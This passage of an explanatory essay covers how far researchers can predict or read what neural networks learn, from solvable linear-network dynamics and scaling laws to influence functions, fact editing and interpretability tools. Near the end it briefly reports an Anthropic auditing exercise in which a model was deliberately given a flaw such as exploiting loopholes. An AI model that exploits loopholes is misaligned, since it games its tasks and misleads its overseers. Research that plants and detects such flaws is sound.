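| sour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into patterns called modes. Each mode links a group of objects to a group of properties, and its singular value, s, measures the strength of the link. This table has four modes. One links tires and coal as black things, and another links bananas and lemons as yellow things. The other two distinguish the objects within each group, since tires roll but coal burns, and bananas peel but lemons are sour.

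The singular values come from counting properties. A tire has two properties and shares one with coal, so the squared singular value is 2 + 1 = 3 for each color mode and 2 − 1 = 1 for each contrast. The singular values s are therefore √3 ≈ 1.73 and 1.

If training starts from small random weights, the strength a of each mode at time t is approximately

a(t) = s e<sup>2st/T</sup> / (e<sup>2st/T</sup> − 1 + s/a₀),

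where a₀ is the mode's strength at the start and T is a time constant, which is longer for a smaller learning rate. The strength grows at a rate of 2a(s − a)/T. Growth is slow at first because a mode has to pass through both layers, and neither layer learns it quickly until the other transmits it. It speeds up and then slows again as a approaches s.

A mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (T/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1).

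With a₀ = 0.001, this is about 2.15T for the color modes and 3.45T for the contrasts, so the network learns color first. Its scores for particular facts are sums over the modes. For example, the score for "coal rolls" is a<sub>color</sub>/(2√3) − a<sub>contrast</sub>/2. Some of the scores change like this:

| Time | "Tires are black" | "Tires roll" | "Coal rolls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1T | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
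| 2T | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3T | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 4T | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 5T | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

For a while the network gives "coal rolls" a positive score, although no training example supports it. It has learned that tires and coal belong together but not yet how they differ, so it partly extends the properties of each to the other. The score peaks at about 0.35, near 2.8T. The peak would reach 0.5 if the network finished learning color before it began learning the contrasts, and it rises to about 0.47 with a starting strength a thousand times smaller. Saxe and colleagues found the same kind of error in a network that temporarily predicts that salmon can fly, and they compare it to young children's belief that worms have bones.

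A network with only one layer of weights would end up with the same scores, but Saxe and colleagues prove that it never makes these temporary errors. All its modes grow at the same relative rate, so the contrast cancels the false score for coal from the start. The two-layer network can make such errors because of its extra layer, which is specified in the training code, and the error is about coal rather than lemons because of the data.

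The calculation also predicts how the network will generalize. Suppose someone teaches it a new property of tires by changing only the weights between the hidden numbers and that property. At 3T, the network would also assign the property to coal, with a score of about 0.70. At the end of training, when it distinguishes tires from coal better, the score for coal would be only 0.27. The score for bananas would be 0 at both times.

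### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds when the learning rate is small, the inputs are uncorrelated, both layers start with about the same strength in each mode, and the modes start out nearly separate. Small random initial weights come close enough to these starting conditions that Saxe and colleagues could match the formula to simulated training. The formula does not apply to a network that has already learned a lot, such as a chatbot that a company trains further on new examples.

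The seed can still affect the timing. If the contrast between tires and coal happened to start at a strength of 0.02 instead of 0.001, it would reach half strength at about 1.95T, before color. The data favor learning color first, but they guarantee it only if the modes start about equally weak.

Nor does the calculation give the individual weights. The two layers have the form

W₁ = R√A Vᵀ and W₂ = U√A Rᵀ.

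The data determine U and V, which describe the modes, and A contains their strengths. R is an arbitrary rotation of the hidden numbers, and it cancels when the layers are multiplied. Two networks with different seeds can therefore have different weights and the same scores. If both start from small weights, the similarity between any two objects, measured by their hidden numbers, is also nearly the same in both networks. Saxe and colleagues found that networks starting from large weights can give the same answers even when these similarities differ.

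The most restrictive assumption is that the layers are linear, meaning that they only multiply and add. The network could have an extra input for "muddy", but it would have to change the score for black by the same amount for every object. If mud took 1 off the score, a muddy tire would correctly go from 1 to 0, but a muddy banana would go from 0 to −1. Such a network cannot handle even the exceptions that Byrnes mentions when he introduces the tire example.

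More realistic networks show some of the same behavior. Saxe and colleagues compare their results with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which also separated plants from animals before separating birds from fish. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to a simplified model of predicting the next word, and finds that concepts emerge from the main patterns in the data. In one version, changing how the loss weights the errors makes the network learn all the patterns at the same time. The order of learning therefore depends on both the data and the loss function, and can't be derived from either alone.

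### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues treat solvable networks like this one as one of five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They call the theory "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that study how forces move objects. They think the main obstacle to understanding such a fully measurable process is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Stein and Raidl would call the same situation learning opacity, so the disagreement is partly about words. The more important difference is that Simon and colleagues expect to find simple regularities beneath the complexity.

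Theorists find some regularities by imagining an infinitely large network. Very wide networks can learn in two ways, depending on how the code scales their starting weights and outputs. In the "lazy" regime, the weights barely move, but their small changes add up to a large change in the output. The hidden features stay as random as they were at the start. In the "rich" regime, the features adapt to the data. Simon and colleagues show both regimes in a network with 200 hidden neurons by changing a single multiplier from 30 to 0.1. A reader of the code could use that number to predict whether the network would develop new features, but not what they would be.

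Theorists have also learned to separate the effects of the many settings in a training script. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers must search for it again at each size. A method called maximal update parameterization rescales the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant across widths. Engineers can then find the rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Stein and Raidl thought understanding should provide this kind of foresight, although here it covers only whether training will go well.

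Other evidence comes from simple laws that researchers found by experiment. One concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 gives a factor of −0.5 and the steps shrink, but a curvature of 25 gives −1.5 and they grow.

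When a network is trained on all the data at every step, its sharpness tends to rise until it is close to the limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay there. Anyone who sees a learning rate of 0.1 in the code can therefore predict that the trained network will have a sharpness of about 20, without training it or knowing what the data describe.

The last line of evidence is that different systems often learn similar things. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues suggest that trained networks may mainly reflect the structure of their data, which would make the details of the code less important. They also note that the apparent similarity of networks' internal features depends on how researchers measure it. Networks can also be similar overall and still differ on particular facts.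 For example, Van der Wal's small language models often disagreed on multiple-choice questions.

Most of these results concern averages over many weights or examples. Simon and colleagues chose this level because they consider it nearly hopeless to follow each weight in a practical system. They compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world.

They also address the objection that decades of work have not produced a theory. They reply that successful large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that other sciences took decades too. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they don't show that the attempt will succeed. They agree that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but argue that partial theories are useful in the meantime. The method for transferring learning rates supports this argument.

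Another objection is that people care about a model's behavior, which a theory of weights and gradients is too low-level to explain. Simon and colleagues accept that their physics of learning cannot answer questions about meaning on its own. They expect researchers will also need a psychology of models to study their capabilities, personality and goals. Some skeptics expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think people working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, and that human oversight of AI would in any case need a theory people can understand.

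### Predicting the loss

The most widely used laws of this kind are scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss will fall as developers increase its size, its data or its computing power. Developers train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to the model they want to build. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual form as

L(C) = L<sub>∞</sub> + A·C<sup>−α</sup>,

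where C is the amount of computation, L<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and A and α are numbers fitted to the small runs. Errors in α matter more the further the curve extends. Suppose that α is 0.05, give or take 0.005. Ten times as much computation as the largest small run would reduce the loss above the floor to about 89 percent of its value, with an uncertainty of about 1 percentage point. For a thousand times as much, the figure is 71 percent, and the uncertainty is about 2.5 points.

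These forecasts can be very accurate. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent in predictions for new mixtures of training data and for models of up to 7 billion weights. But *Skaling* (2026), from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, finds that standard formulas are inaccurate when a model has very little or very much data for its size, because they treat the effects of size and data as independent. A formula that lets the two interact reduced the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

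Fitting a curve in this way requires training some models first. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, instead derived the rate of improvement from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n<sup>−β</sup>. The other is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict from more of the preceding text. With n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty above a floor falls as n<sup>−γ</sup>.

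The derivation takes three steps:

1. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured links is about P<sup>−1/2</sup>. A model can detect a link only if it is stronger than the noise, so the longest useful distance satisfies n<sup>−β</sup> = P<sup>−1/2</sup>, which gives n = P<sup>1/(2β)</sup>.
2. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is about n<sup>−γ</sup>.
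3. Putting the first result into the second gives a loss above the floor proportional to P<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is

0.325 / (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185.

Ten times as much text should therefore let a model use context about 3.7 times as far back and reduce the part of its loss above the floor by about 35 percent. Halving that part would take about 42 times as much text. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, so the same tenfold increase should reduce that part by only 28 percent. Both predictions agreed, within the margins of error, with the losses of transformers the team trained.

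This prediction about learning comes from the statistics of the data, with no number adjusted to fit the loss curve. But the team had to use trained models to estimate γ, because counting every long sequence of words would take far too much text. The tests also covered context of only a few tens of tokens, whereas large commercial models can use more than 100,000. The prediction assumes that the model learns quickly within the useful distance, which depends on the architecture, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

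### Tracing an answer to training documents

Scaling laws treat the data as a single mass. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, ask about individual examples. They estimate how a model's output would change if its developers removed one example and trained it again. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated change in the weights is

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z),

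where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the removed example z, and H is a table that gives the curvature of the average loss for every pair of weights. Multiplying this change by the gradient of a particular output gives the effect on that output.

A model with one weight shows how the estimate works. Suppose the weight is the model's score for "tires are black", the loss is half the squared error, and the data are nine black tires and one white one. The best score is 0.9, and H is 1. The gradient on the white tire is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so removing it should raise the score by an estimated 0.9/10 = 0.09, to 0.99. Retraining on the nine black tires would give exactly 1. The gradient on a black tire is −0.1, so the estimated score after removing one is 0.89. Retraining would give 8/9, or about 0.889. The white tire has nine times as much influence as any black one because it is the exception.

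For a language model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests several approximations on the pretraining of language models. In its tests, the examples with the highest estimated influence were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. How often they did depended on the property, the size of the model and the approximation. A search for the source of "tires are usually black" might therefore return a document about tires that never mentions their color.

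It is also easier to show that training documents are relevant to a model's behavior than to show that they caused it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. Retraining without the documents is a direct check, but it is expensive. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, this check took about 5,700 processor-hours. That would cost about $11,400 at the $2 per hour that Ettinger's team assumed for Olmo 3.

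Other attribution methods may point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. This would matter in a dispute over whether a model's answer came from a particular author's work.

A training example's influence can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted from theory that training on one example could improve a model's performance on another at one stage and worsen it later. They confirmed this in a toy model that learns broad categories before narrow ones, and found similar shifts in language models. A single score for each document, calculated at the end of training, would not show these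 changes.

Influence functions connect a model's answer to its training data, but they are a weaker case for prediction than the tire and coal network because they need the gradients of the trained model. They also don't show how the weights produce the answer, so even an accurate list of influential documents would not explain why the model output "red" for the tires on a new bicycle.

### The missing description of the data

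The calculation about tires and coal was possible because the data fit into a table with 24 entries. The fact that tires are black was already one of those entries. From the table, the theory predicted the order of learning, the temporary mistake about coal and the way new facts would spread, which are hard to see in the table itself. For a language model, the equivalent of the table is trillions of words of text, and nobody has a compact description of what they contain.

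Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs both a theory of deep learning and a theory of data, in response to the objection that it needs only the second. They list the theory of natural data among their open problems, and hope that networks learn mostly from a small set of statistics that researchers could measure and put into their equations. Cagnetta and colleagues found two such statistics, both exponents, that were enough to predict how fast the loss falls. But two exponents for the whole of Wikipedia cannot include particular facts, such as the color of tires. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues invite readers to write down a function that uses pixel values to tell dogs from cats, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is so hard. Byrnes gives much the same reason for expecting an AGI to learn its knowledge.

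Even a very accurate forecast of a model's average loss gives almost no information about whether the model will get a particular fact right. Suppose that one token in ten million is the color of a tire, and that a model gives the right color a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.9. Its loss on those tokens is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3, but its average loss rises by only 0.00000023. If the average loss is 2, a forecast that is off by 0.15 percent is off by 0.003, which is about 13,000 times the increase caused by the tire mistake.

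Searching the data is a more direct way to predict what a model will know. If the training text states thousands of times that tires are black, a large model will very probably learn it, and seeing why requires no theory. A search works less well when an answer depends on combining facts or on a pattern that no document states. For those questions, the only reliable method at present is to train the model and test it.

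## What has been learned by reading the weights

Once a model exists, anyone can test whether it completes "most tires are" with "black", but finding out how its weights produce that word takes much more work. Researchers have tried both, and they have measured models' knowledge of typical colors, one of the few kinds of everyday fact for which this has been done.

### Typical colors in text

A model that learns only from text is at a disadvantage in learning the colors of things, because people seldom write down what everyone knows. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) studies this tendency, called reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because writers mention a banana's color mostly when it is unusual.

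Paik's team asked online workers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of the 11 basic colors. For 198 of the objects, such as carrots, one color dominates. In the books, a color word comes before the names of these objects only 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 20.3 percent for objects like shirts and cars, which come in any color. Someone who guessed the color of each of the 198 objects from its most common color phrase in the books would be right 43.9 percent of the time.

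Language models at the time did no better. GPT-2 got 40.4 percent of the single-colored objects right, and Facebook's RoBERTa got 42.9 percent. The models' rankings of colors also correlated more closely with the phrase counts (0.63 on average) than with people's ratings (0.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

Larger models soon did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested models with up to 540 billion weights on the same objects. Given five examples, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3 percent of the single-colored objects right, and Google's PaLM got 80.8 percent. Liu's team looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes and found only one clearly wrong, a red picnic basket. The others were debatable, such as calling mangoes yellow instead of orange.

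As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion weights, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the phrase counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The largest models were therefore not just repeating the most common phrase. They may have learned from longer passages, or from how writers use words like "most". When Liu and colleagues replaced "most" with "few" in their question, GPT-3 gave the typical color much less often, as it should. But they counted phrases in Google Books and Wikipedia, not in the models' training text, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

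In *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, Mukherjee (2024) had GPT-4 rate how strongly people associate various concepts, including abstract ones, with 71 colors. GPT-4's ratings predicted human ratings about as well as the best methods that work from images.

These results cast some doubt on predicting what a model knows by searching its training data. Someone who counted phrases about bananas, for example, might expect the model to call them green.

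### Models that learn from pictures

Pictures should make up for some of what text leaves out. Paik and colleagues found that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, contained better information about typical colors than the text-only models did. But *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that people leave certain kinds of information out of captions, and that models trained on those captions do poorly at the corresponding kinds of reasoning. Giving the caption writers better instructions helped.

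It is also hard to tell whether a network's internal numbers for a picture of a yellow banana contain information about bananas or only about the color yellow. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) turned pictures of 708 kinds of object gray, evened out the brightness, and ran them through networks trained on images. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, to predict each object's usual color. They tested the probe only on kinds of object it had not been trained on, so it could not rely on memorizing that bananas are yellow and had to use something that gray bananas have in common with gray lemons.

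With DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, the probe gave the right color for 42 to 48 percent of objects, depending on the size of the network. Always guessing the most common color would have been right for 14 percent. Some of the signal may come from texture or material, since leafy things are often green. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

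Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, tested what happens when a picture contradicts a stored fact. They recolored photographs of 575 objects, turning a strawberry blue, for example, and showed them to three models that accept both images and text. The models were right more than 80 percent of the time when asked "What color is this strawberry?" When asked "What color are most strawberries?", they were right 84 to 87 percent of the time with an ordinary photograph, but only 38 to 47 percent with a recolored one.

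The score with ordinary photographs doesn't prove that a model has stored knowledge, because the model could read the answer off the picture. Golovanevsky's team found better evidence by converting the internal numbers at each layer into a provisional answer. When one of the models was asked about the color of most strawberries, the probability of the usual color rose in the middle and later layers before the color in the picture overtook it near the end, so the model had the fact but gave a different answer.

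A model asked about tires in general could answer about the brown tire in a photograph, but models also make the opposite mistake and answer a question about the photograph as if it were about tires in general. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that most models named an object's color correctly only about 30 percent of the time in images designed to be counterintuitive. It suggests that the models attached colors to the wrong objects or that their expectations interfered with identifying the colors shown. The two benchmarks use different images and models, so it is unclear how often each mistake happens in ordinary use.

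### How a model recalls a fact

Most research on where models store facts uses named people and places, which come with ready-made lists of facts. It also relies on the structure of the transformer. For every token in its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called a state, and each layer adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention copies information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the state of the final token to predict the next one.

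Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the states that matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They ran the model normally and saved every state. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that it usually failed. In a third run they kept the noise but put back one of the saved states, and calculated

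effect of a state = P("Seattle" with the noise and that state restored) − P("Seattle" with the noise).

They did this for 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, about a third of the way through the network and at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 points for attention outputs.

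Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network work as a memory. The state for "Space Needle" acts as a key, and the layer outputs a value, a list of numbers that encodes facts about the Space Needle.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out the order of events by blocking parts of the computation in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For a query like "Beats Music is owned by", they found three steps:

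1. The early feed-forward layers fill the state of the subject's last token with related information. When Geva's team converted such states into words, the one for "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers removed about 88 percent of this information.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final token.
3. In later layers, attention uses the relation to pick the right item, "Apple", out of everything in the subject's state.

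The third step has to select the answer from many candidates, because before it the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the words that the subject's state suggested. If tires work the same way, the state for "tires" would first come to include related concepts like rubber, wheels and black, and the third step would then select "black" in response to a question about color.

Geva and colleagues used only queries that the models answered correctly. In GPT-2, attention picked out the answer in 68.2 percent of these cases, which leaves nearly a third of the correct answers unexplained by this mechanism. Some of the facts were outside the feed-forward layers. In 30 percent of the cases where attention picked out the answer, the weights of some attention component already linked the subject to the answer.

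Later research complicated this account. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers do. The training code determines which of these parts a model has, but researchers had to examine trained models to learn which parts held the facts.

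### Changing a fact

If a feed-forward layer is a memory, it should be possible to overwrite an entry. Meng and colleagues did this with a method they call ROME, which could, for example, make GPT-2 place the Space Needle in Paris. They treat one of the layer's tables of weights, W, as a rule that turns each key k into a value Wk, and replace it with

W′ = W + Λ(C<sup>−1</sup>k)ᵀ.

Here k is the key for the subject, Λ is the change needed to produce the new value, and C is a table that records which keys the layer usually receives.

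A memory with two weights shows why C is needed. Suppose the key for tires is (1, 0), the key for coal is (0.6, 0.8), and the weights (1, 0.5) give the score for "black". Multiplying and adding gives a score of 1 for tires and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 for coal. Cutting the first weight to 0 would lower the score for tires to 0, but it would also lower the score for coal to 0.4, because the two keys overlap. If C is calculated from these two keys, the formula gives the weights (0, 1.25) instead. Tires then score 0, and coal still scores 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

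In this example the edit can leave coal unchanged because there are only two keys and two weights. When a layer holds many more facts than there are numbers in a key, an edit usually cannot leave all the other facts unchanged, so ROME is designed to keep the changes to them small. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

Such edits seemed to confirm that Meng's team had found where the facts were stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, the study compared how strongly the tracing method pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked. If the edits replaced the stored facts, the two should have been positively correlated. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other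 layers it was close to zero.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that editors normally change, but the edits still worked.

One possible reason is that every layer adds to the same state. An edit can add enough "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle" without changing whatever produces "Seattle". A programmer could therefore make a model call tires white and still not know where it stores the fact that they are black. Hase's team did not show that the tracing method is wrong about where information is, but their results mean that a successful edit is poor evidence that the method is right.

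Editing is even harder in models that also accept images. Golovanevsky and colleagues note that edits to these models often change unrelated answers or fail when someone rephrases the question. They also expect that a model edited to output "blue" as the color of strawberries would go back to "red" as soon as it was given a photograph of a red one.

### An attempt to read the lookup

Knowing which layers look up a fact doesn't explain how they do it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how a language model looks up facts, neuron by neuron. Neel Nanda had earlier led the work that decoded modular addition, and by then ran an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The researchers chose a narrow task, in which the model names the sport that an athlete plays.

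The team isolated the part of a trained language model that looks up an athlete's sport. It consisted of five feed-forward layers, which took in the tokens of the athlete's name and produced numbers from which a simple formula could determine the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, this reduced network was right 86 percent of the time.

The researchers could not explain what happened in between. They tested several simple hypotheses and ruled some out, but judged that they had mostly failed at their original goal. They argued that this was partly because looking up a fact is a different kind of task from addition. A network that adds can use a rule with intermediate steps that a person can recognize. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a network that has memorized the connection does not have to compute anything meaningful in between. Rules of thumb help with some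 facts, since a name may hint at a country and the country at a sport, but the rest has to be memorized.

The model's knowledge can still be read, since the sport was easy to read from the output of the five layers. The team suggested that researchers could leave the lookup unexplained and study what the rest of the model does with the result. Someone interested in tires could likewise read "black" from the state of the word "tires" without knowing how the weights put it there.

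### Features and circuits

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, describes this problem in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites each state as

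state ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is its strength. There may be millions of features, but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any one input. The few that remain often correspond to something a person can name, such as music that expresses discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up. When Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

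Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from 2024. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be at most 3 percent of the total. A person reading one label per second without a break would need about a year for 30 million features and about 32 years for a billion. Anthropic therefore uses an AI system to write the labels.

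In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published circuit tracing, a method for studying how a model gets from one concept to the next, which features alone do not explain. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, called a transcoder, to compute the same outputs using features that people can interpret. This let them graph which features activated which others on the way to an answer.

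Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Anthropic's team tested this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". As with modular addition, the explanation correctly predicted the effect of changing the network.

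The published figures on coverage are more modest. In an 18-layer test model, the version with substitute layers chose the same next token as the original for only about half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore added correction terms to make up the difference and copied the original model's attention patterns. The resulting graph explains neither the corrections nor the attention patterns. The team said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model did. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a few hours.

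Both methods describe a model's activity on particular inputs. Another line of research splits up the weights themselves. It writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …,

and looks for parts such that only a few are needed for any one input. If this worked on a language model, the part needed for "tires are black" might be one that the model could do without when it talks about music. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published a version of the method in June 2025, but they tested it on small artificial networks whose structure they already knew. Success there shows that the method can recover a known answer, which is a long way from finding an unknown one in a large model.

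### How far can this go?

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability providing what he calls an MRI for AI within five to ten years. This would be a scan that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models. He said Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems by 2027. His main evidence was the speed of recent progress, since a year earlier nobody could trace a model's steps or identify millions of its concepts.

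He also cites an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the tools were necessary, and the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Nanda, by contrast, later called the *Fact Finding* results fairly negative and said they had helped turn him away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In March 2025 his team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognizing kinds of harmful requests that were absent from the training examples, and it made research on the autoencoders a lower priority. By the end of that year the team was describing its approach as pragmatic, meaning that it would choose a practical problem, use whichever method worked best, and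 accept a partial understanding of the model.

The two positions are closer than they sound. A doctor can find a tumor with an MRI scan without being able to explain how the brain works, and Amodei's scan would not require anyone to understand every weight. They differ mainly on whether large collections of features and circuits are the best way to build such a scan. The evidence from probes counts against using these collections to find problems that people can already describe. But training a probe requires labeled examples, so a probe cannot reveal a problem that nobody has thought of, while a list of features might.

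### Too much knowledge, or knowledge in the wrong form

Byrnes attributes the difficulty of reading a model to the amount of knowledge in it, but the athlete example involved very little knowledge. A list assigning each of 10,000 athletes to one of three sports would contain about 16,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes, and anyone could read it. The team at Google DeepMind still could not explain how five layers looked up such facts. The difficulty came from how the facts were stored, with many sharing the same neurons.

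But a better form of storage would not have revealed a hidden rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, and say people understand something when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce it. They allow that a network may have memorized some of its answers, and those answers may have no shorter description.

The main problem in describing a whole model is the amount of knowledge it contains. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and by April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number, mostly by hand. Faster tools could find more, but even if every feature had a clear and accurate label, there might be a billion labels. Someone who wanted to know how the model would answer a question about tires would still have to work out which features mattered and how they interacted. Cyc's builders had the same trouble with far fewer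 assertions.

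## Whether another form of learned knowledge would be easier to read

The team at Google DeepMind could not explain how five layers of a network looked up a few kilobytes of facts about athletes. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by storing what a system learns in another form, such as a causal diagram or a computer program. If the complexity-of-the-world argument is right, changing the form would not help enough, because any record of tires, balloons and everything else would be too large to understand.

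### Labels in a causal diagram

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* starts with a diagram of the kind used by Judea Pearl, a pioneer in the mathematics of cause and effect. Arrows run from the season to rain and to a lawn sprinkler, from rain and the sprinkler to a wet sidewalk, and from the wet sidewalk to a slippery one. The diagram is easy to follow, but Wentworth points out that the calculation never uses the labels. It would give the same answers if random strings replaced "season" and "sprinkler", and the same mathematics could describe how his sleep depends on exercise and the temperature of his room.

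Suppose that in a given season there is a 30 percent chance of rain and, independently, a 30 percent chance that the sprinkler is on, and that either one makes the sidewalk wet. The sidewalk is then wet with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the chance that it rained, given a wet sidewalk, is 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers this to 0.30, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. If rain and the sprinkler were labeled only x₂ and x₃, a reader could still work out that learning about x₃ lowers the probability of x₂ from 0.59 to 0.30, but not that x₂ is rain.

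Wentworth sees finding out what x₂ stands for as the whole task of interpretability. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to trees have connected part of the network to something in the world, and they would have to do the same for every node of an unlabeled diagram. Even if a node is labeled "tree", someone still has to check that it tracks trees. He suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are winning, since nobody assumes they know what an unlabeled neuron means.

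Several readers replied that engineers usually connect their labels to the world. A value called "season" may come from a calendar, and one called "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. This works for a system's inputs. But a system that learned about the whole world would have to create most of its nodes itself, and nobody would have time to name a billion of them.

The readers also disagreed about what a label has to achieve. One imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels, and called it interpretable because anyone could foresee that it would fail in autumn. Another called it uninterpretable because anyone who took it for a tree detector would be wrong. The program is easy to understand when described as a green-pixel detector, but the label "tree detector" is misleading.

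### What structure adds

Removing the labels from a causal diagram leaves its structure in place. If each of the five nodes in the sprinkler diagram has two possible values, listing the probability of every combination takes 31 numbers. The diagram needs only 11, because it specifies which nodes affect each other directly:

P(all five) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

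A diagram with such probabilities attached is called a Bayes net. One commenter argued that a system built on a Bayes net reaches its conclusions by a known inference procedure, whereas a neural network could be doing almost any kind of computation. Researchers would count it as great progress to discover that a neural network was running a known procedure on a huge Bayes net, even if most of that Bayes net remained unreadable. Engineers who use a Bayes net directly already know which procedure their system runs.

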